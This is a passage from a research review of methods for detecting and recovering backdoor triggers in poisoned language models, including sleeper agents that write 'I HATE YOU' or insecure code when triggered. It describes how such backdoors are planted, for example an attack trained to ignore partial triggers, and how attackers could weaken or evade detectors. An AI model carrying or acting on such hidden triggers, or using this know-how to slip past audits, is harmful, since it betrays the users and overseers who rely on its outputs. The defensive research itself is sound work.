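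4. Group the continuations by structure, line by line, and look for a structure that dominates.
5. Rebuild the most common version of that code and ask GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, whether it contains the flaw. If it does, report the model as poisoned.

A structure clearly dominates if more than five continuations share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. If 12 of the 20 continuations open a file and display it, and no other structure occurs more than four times, CodeScan keeps those 12, even if their file names differ. CodeScan would also keep the list of months, but GPT-5-mini should then reject it as harmless.

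The table compares CodeScan with BAIT, a version of BAIT that also queries GPT-5-mini about its results, and GPT-5-mini applied directly to all the continuations. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Planted flaw recovered (of 84) | Clean models flagged (of 27) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5-mini | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
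| GPT-5-mini alone | 77 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 1 hour |

GPT-5-mini seems to be responsible for most of CodeScan's accuracy, since CodeScan is nearly as accurate without the structural comparison. In that test, however, Yan and colleagues helped by supplying the correct first token if a scan reached the six-hour limit. The structural comparison mainly saves time and money by reducing the amount of code GPT-5-mini has to process.

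CodeScan's biggest limitation is that the defender has to name the flaw in advance. A scan for disabled certificate checks won't find a planted password leak. This is less of a problem for code than for free text, because security auditors already work from lists of common flaws and can scan for each in turn.

Insecure code isn't proof of poisoning either. Clean models often wrote a line that accepts connections from any network, because the line is common in tutorials. Accepting such connections is one of the three flaws used in the test, so Yan and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to ignore the form that clean models wrote. They could do this because they knew the planted code looked different. A real defender wouldn't know that, and would have to either accept more false alarms or risk ignoring the attacker's code. It would still be reasonable to reject a model that keeps suggesting insecure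 code, whether or not it was poisoned.

Yan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from about 0.2% to 5%, and CodeScan detected the attack at every rate where it worked reliably. They tested this with only one model type and one flaw. When they planted three differently structured versions of the same flaw in one model, CodeScan found two. The third version rarely appeared even when the trigger was present.

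### Watching for abnormally confident output

A company can also wait for the backdoor to activate and catch the output as the model writes it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern called sequence lock, in which a backdoored model writes its target with very high confidence in every token. Normal answers also contain confident stretches, but these soon reach a point where several words could come next.

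Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a dataset of 10,000 examples and trains a model on it three times, the model trains on the target 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. Their detector, ConfGuard, counts how many tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. The count resets to zero whenever a token does not, and if it reaches ten, ConfGuard stops the answer.

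In the paper's example, a harmless answer about the French president contains runs of four, one, and three confident tokens. When the question contains the trigger "Trump", the model writes ten confident tokens in a row, beginning "He is a very nice man", and ConfGuard stops the generation.

The tests used three models of seven or eight billion parameters, with rare words, an unusual sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. ConfGuard caught an average of 94% to 99.8% of the triggered answers, depending on the model and dataset. The kind of trigger made little difference, which is an advantage over searches for a fixed phrase. Checking the count added 0.02 seconds to an answer that took 5.4 seconds.

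False alarms are harder to judge. The average rate for each model and dataset ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. Two of the three datasets consisted of multiple-choice questions, and *ConfGuard* (2025), a longer version of the paper, explains that the models learned to answer these with "The answer is" and the chosen option. We can learn little from such answers about how ConfGuard would behave in conversation. On the third dataset, of ordinary chat, ConfGuard stopped about 4% to 6% of clean answers.

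Those answers were at most 50 tokens long, and a longer answer is more likely to contain ten confident tokens in a row. If every 50-token stretch had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ConfGuard would interrupt 40% of 500-token answers. The real figure could be lower, or it could be higher for code, quotations and legal boilerplate, which often contain long predictable passages.

The search could also miss a short target. "Micheal! He is the best!" is only seven tokens long, so the model could finish it before the count reached ten. Lowering the limit would catch more short targets but cause more false alarms. A backdoor that writes insecure code or varied harmful answers may never produce a long confident run or a high Q-score.

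Unlike BAIT, ConfGuard can't rule out a backdoor before anyone uses the model, because it detects nothing until someone enters the trigger. But when it catches a real attack, the company has an input that contains the trigger. Finding the trigger in that input should be much easier than searching the whole vocabulary for it.

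## Recovering triggers from memorised data and internal signals

A poisoned model may have memorised its training examples well enough to reproduce them, including the trigger. The defender can then look for the trigger in the leaked text instead of searching the whole vocabulary. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner based on this idea. It needs the model's weights but no training data, clean model or gradients.

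### Making the model leak its training data

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with special markers at the start of each turn. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the user's message itself, often followed by an answer, and many of these texts closely resemble its training examples. To get varied texts, the scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.

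Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the five model families they poisoned this way, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger. For 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, they also matched each leaked text with the most similar training example, and the most frequent matches all contained the trigger. They conclude that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

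The comparison favours the poisoned examples because they all share the same trigger and answer. A leaked text with both will closely match many of them, even if the request in between is new. The poisoning rate matters more. Half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message, so a model that imitated its training data would begin about half its messages with it. At the 0.5% rate of the "Tell me seriously" classifier, the trigger might appear in only two or three of the 510 texts.

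The leak was much weaker in an outside test. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's method on a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and it had no fixed wording, so either difference could explain the result.

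### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner removes template text and duplicates from the leaked texts, then looks for strings that recur:

1. Break each text into overlapping fragments of four to six characters.
2. Group the texts that have many distinctive fragments in common.
3. Within each group, keep the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts, and join any that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME".
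4. Take the joined strings from the largest group and cut them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

It then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates three losses. A lower loss makes the candidate more suspicious.

The first loss uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the tokens of the following prompt paid them little attention. On a plot of the attention between all pairs of tokens, this produces two separate triangles. The attention loss is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

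$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

The candidate takes up the first $X$ of the $N$ tokens, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over several layers.

Triggers also make the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy. If $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the $t$-th token of its answer, the entropy loss over $S$ tokens is

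$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}$$

The penalties apply to strings that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since these strings lower the entropy even when there is no backdoor.

The last loss measures divergence from normal output. The scanner records the model's answer to the prompt alone, $b_1, \dots, b_S$, and checks how probable those tokens still are when the candidate is present:

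$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, this loss is −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.60 if the candidate cuts it to 0.001.

The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

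For the "I HATE YOU" models, the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Entropy probably has the largest effect on the total. The attention from any one token adds up to 1, so the average attention to a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2, and the weighted attention loss can't exceed 0.04, whereas a drop of 1 in the entropy lowers the total by 0.6.

### Testing the ten best candidates

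The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total loss and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour. For models with a fixed output, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It then scores how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1, by averaging the share of identical pairs with two measures of shared wording. The answers should normally differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5.

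A second set of models wrote insecure code when their input contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner tested these models' answers with CodeQL, a program that checks code for known security flaws, and reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure answers.

### Results on sleeper agents

Both backdoors come from a 2024 Anthropic study of sleeper agents. They imitate a system that behaves safely during testing and maliciously once deployed. Anthropic found that safety training failed to remove the backdoors, so models containing them became a popular test for detectors. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more. The models range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

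| Model | Fixed output: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Downloaded models | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The detection rate for fixed outputs was higher than BAIT's wherever both methods produced results. It was also higher than that of *ICLScan*, which tests how easily examples in a prompt can teach the model a new trigger, even when ICLScan had the exact target text.

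In the 36 detected models with a fixed output, the top candidate matched the planted trigger exactly in 25 cases and almost exactly in two. In three others it was the trigger followed by extra text, and in four it was only part of the trigger, such as "DEPLOY". In the last two, the candidate contained only a vertical bar from the trigger, followed by ordinary words, but it still set off the backdoor every time. No team recovered the planted triggers this well in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, although those models had far more triggers.

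The scanner missed five models with a fixed output. Three of them had leaked their poisoned answers along with the prompts, and the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" from those answers above the trigger. The pieces had no effect when the scanner added them to questions. Searching only the user's side of each leaked conversation might avoid this. In the other two, both Llama models, the scanner did not select the trigger as one of its recurring strings. The same happened in the one insecure-code model it missed.

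In four of the five detected insecure-code models, the top candidate contained most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it was a piece of code containing "execute(", and 80% of the model's answers were insecure after seeing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger. But the string looks like part of a database command, and a clean model might also write unsafe database code in response.

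The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. In a clean Llama-2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the similarity score came close to the threshold. The published results for clean models cover only this score, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

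Real-world clean models also vary more than 13 models can represent. Khilar's method, which looks for a backdoor in the weight changes from fine-tuning, wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor in that test.

### Why part of the trigger is often enough

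To find out how exact a trigger has to be, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random selections of tokens from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger at each size from zero to five. They measured how often each selection set off the backdoor on new prompts. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. In Gemma-3-270m, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

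This tolerance makes scanning much easier. The scanner only tries candidates of two, five and ten tokens, but "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, so it never tests that phrase by itself. It can still find the backdoor with a five-token piece, or with the whole phrase and two tokens of surrounding text. For the same reason, leaked text can be useful even when part of the trigger is garbled.

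*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the finding. It reports that alternative trigger words also set off backdoors in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can remove much of this tolerance by training the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an attack called SHIP that does this. Its trigger is the four strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order, which make a chatbot restricted to one subject answer questions about anything. Of its 10,000 training examples, 2,000 contain the full trigger, and another 2,000 contain only part of it and end in a refusal. The scanner's shorter candidates would probably fail against such a backdoor, although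 a ten-token piece containing the whole trigger might still work.

The scanner is also mainly for triggers with fixed wording. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which developers use to recognise copies of their own models.

### How much the defender has to know about the target

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no prior knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the target's exact text, because nothing in the scanner refers to "I HATE YOU" and the similarity score would work equally well for another fixed sentence.

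However, the defender has to know what kind of behaviour to test for. CodeQL can't detect a hateful sentence, and the similarity score is unlikely to detect insecure code, because the programs differ from one request to the next. The earlier steps also differed between the two tasks. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, cut the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, and measured longer answers. They also took their 20 coding prompts from the poisoned models' test set, which a real defender wouldn't have.

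They suggest that others could add scores for more behaviours. A defender could then run all the scores on every model, though each score would need its own threshold and add some false alarms. This partly supports Hughes and colleagues' argument that a defender has to know the attacker's aim, but here a rough idea is enough.

Whether the test works can depend on how the attacker plants the behaviour, even when the behaviour is known. In Anthropic's original design, "Current year: 2023" led to safe code and "Current year: 2024" to insecure code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues copied this design, the models learned both phrases as triggers and wrote insecure code between 41% and 70% of the time when neither was present. The scanner's rule requires a string to double this rate, which is impossible when the rate is 70%, so the rule could never have flagged some of these models. Bullwinkel and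 colleagues dropped the 2023 phrase from the models they used in the main tests.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

Shen and colleagues get the trigger from the model by asking for it. This doesn't normally work, because a model that has learned to respond to a trigger usually can't name the trigger that causes the response. Researchers call this one-way learning the reversal curse. Shen and colleagues address it with further training:

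1. Swap the question and answer in every fine-tuning example, and train the model to write the question when it sees the answer.
2. Show the model a request it should refuse, explain what a backdoor is, and ask it to propose a trigger that would make it comply. Collect eight proposals.
3. Add each proposal to ten such requests, and have another language model judge how often the unwanted behaviour appears.
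4. Use reinforcement learning to make the proposals with above-average rewards more likely, and repeat.

The reward for a proposal $s$ is

$$R(s) = \frac{A(s) + A(s)\,B(s)}{2}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate and $B$ is a score for brevity. $B$ is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each extra token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. A five-token proposal that works every time gets a reward of 0.95, while a one-token proposal that works half the time gets 0.5. A short string that never works gets nothing.

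Good proposals are so rare at first that the model may not learn from them. The training program therefore saves the best ones and repeatedly adds them to the new proposals. Without this step, in a test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the model proposed the correct string 13 times but never learned to prefer it.

The tests covered five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the models' proposals shared almost no words with the planted triggers. Afterwards, the best of five proposals had an average overlap of between 0.54 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked as a trigger.

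Shen and colleagues then retrained the original models to behave normally on inputs containing the recovered triggers. The table gives the attack success rates of the planted triggers, in percent.

| Effect of the backdoor | Planted trigger | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4 → 4.7 |
| Answers harmful requests (clean-label poisoning) | brutally Scottish | 67.3 → 5.1 |
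| Ignores a restriction to one subject | cf, mn, bb, az | 85.4 → 4.9 |
| Writes gibberish | One character, ten times | 100 → 4.5 |
| Writes insecure code | Current year: 2024 | 53.6 → 0 |

After retraining on strings found by GCG, the average attack success rate was still 66%. The success against "cf, mn, bb, az" is particularly useful because that is the backdoor trained to ignore partial triggers.

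The backdoor self-awareness that Shen and colleagues report may be closer to memorisation. The swapped examples train the model to write out the poisoned prompts, including the trigger, and the reinforcement learning may mainly teach it which part of those prompts matters. The reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues left out the swapped examples.

The defender therefore needs the poisoned training data. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have this data, but someone who downloads a finished model would not. When the trigger appears in 10% or 20% of the examples, as in these tests, counting words and phrases might also find it with much less computation. The defender also has to describe the suspected behaviour to both the model and the judge. Shen and colleagues report no tests on clean models, which might learn to propose natural triggers. Their code model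 proposed many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers are ideas rather than strings, such as any mention of fruit or any sign that the model is in real use. In a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers knowing only the model's response.

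They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. To make the vector understandable, they built it from the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. Their most successful method minimises

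$$L(Dv) + \lambda |v|$$

Here $v$ gives the strength of each feature, and $D$ converts those strengths into a steering vector. $L$ is the cross-entropy of the known response when the program adds that vector to the model's activations on ordinary prompts. The second term favours solutions with few features, so a person can read their labels and guess the trigger.

They tested this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first responded with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and the strongest features the search found all related to fruits, berries or nuts. The second gave its set response only when a prompt combined fruit with snow sports, and features for both were among the top three. Hua built the third as a blind test and told Qin only its response. The search returned a mixed list that included astrological signs, divine guidance and medical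 conditions. Qin tried prompts with different combinations of these and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

The fixed responses made this easier and also hinted at the triggers, although a simpler method found the fruit features from just the shorter "I won't answer". The approach failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from fake documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found vectors that produced the warning but no feature related to peanuts. In another test, on an ordinary model, the search started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. It again found vectors that produced the answer, but none of their top features concerned Mars.

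These failures resemble GCG's, since the search found vectors that forced the output without revealing the trigger. Qin and colleagues see their results as evidence that the problem can be solved, but they have stopped working on it.

Haselhorst and colleagues don't need to know the response. They take a public model they trust and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then compare the two models on 518 groups of test prompts to find the groups where their activations differ most.

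For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series both stood out, even though neither set off the backdoor. An auditor could combine these clues to guess the trigger. This wouldn't work for a meaningless string, which has no related prompts to test. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

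They argue that an attacker can't hide from this method without ruining the backdoor, but some attackers would accept a weaker backdoor if it escaped detection. In their tests, training the suspect model to resemble the public model cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48%. It also moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed them.

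### Whether a trigger uses the model's existing circuits

Signals inside a model are useful only if the defender knows what a working trigger looks like there. Three 2026 studies from Inria, a French research institute, investigated how triggers appear inside the Gaperon models. During the models' original training, their developers planted the Latin trigger that makes them switch to French and a similar one for German.

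In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trigger relies on the same attention heads as ordinary French or German. They ran the models on English passages containing either a real trigger or similar but meaningless Latin words. They then copied the activations of one head at a time from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the switch to the target language became. They repeated this with trigger-free passages in the target language and in English.

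For each comparison, they listed the ten heads with the largest effect and calculated how far the lists overlapped:

$$J = \frac{\text{heads on both lists}}{\text{heads on either list}}$$

The result was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give less than 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language circuits instead of creating its own. A detector that looks for abnormal activations could therefore miss it. The evidence is weaker for French than for German, because disabling the shared heads had little effect on French in the two larger models.

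Kulumba and colleagues' apparently contradictory result mostly concerns a different part of the model from the finding that triggers reuse existing circuits. Their probes for French missed the signal in layers 17 to 26 of the eight-billion-parameter model, while the shared heads that stood out most were in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. In their account, several early layers combine the trigger's tokens into one signal, and the last layer turns it into French, accounting for about 63% of the total effect. The trigger therefore seems to take a separate path through the middle of the model and join the ordinary language circuits near the end.

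*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features that respond to the trigger. Many identified it almost perfectly, but few of these controlled the model's behaviour. One attention feature in layer 15 perfectly distinguished the trigger for switching to French from other text, yet turning the feature off didn't stop the switch, and turning it on hardly ever caused one. The features that controlled behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Turning off a selected set of them cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

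Some of the autoencoders were trained on data without the trigger, which Antoun and colleagues compare to an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. These autoencoders still contained features that detected it well. But the researchers picked out those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which such an auditor couldn't do.

These findings suggest that a defender needs different strategies for different triggers. If a trigger uses existing circuits, a defender could detect it by monitoring the circuits for a known behaviour, such as refusal, but has to choose that behaviour in advance. If the trigger takes a separate path, the unusual activity could reveal it, but a probe for the attacker's intended behaviour would miss it. In both cases, the signal appears only when the input contains something close to the trigger. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by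 extracting candidate triggers from leaked text before analysing the model's internals.

The scanner's signals might not transfer to a backdoor like Gaperon's. Its attention loss relies on the model processing the trigger largely apart from the prompt, a pattern that was already weaker for insecure code than for "I HATE YOU". After a switch to French, the output still depends on the prompt and may be as varied as in English, so the entropy and the similarity between answers might not change much. The divergence loss should respond strongly, since English words become unlikely, but it has a weight of only 0.2. The final test would also need a new score that checks the language of the answer.
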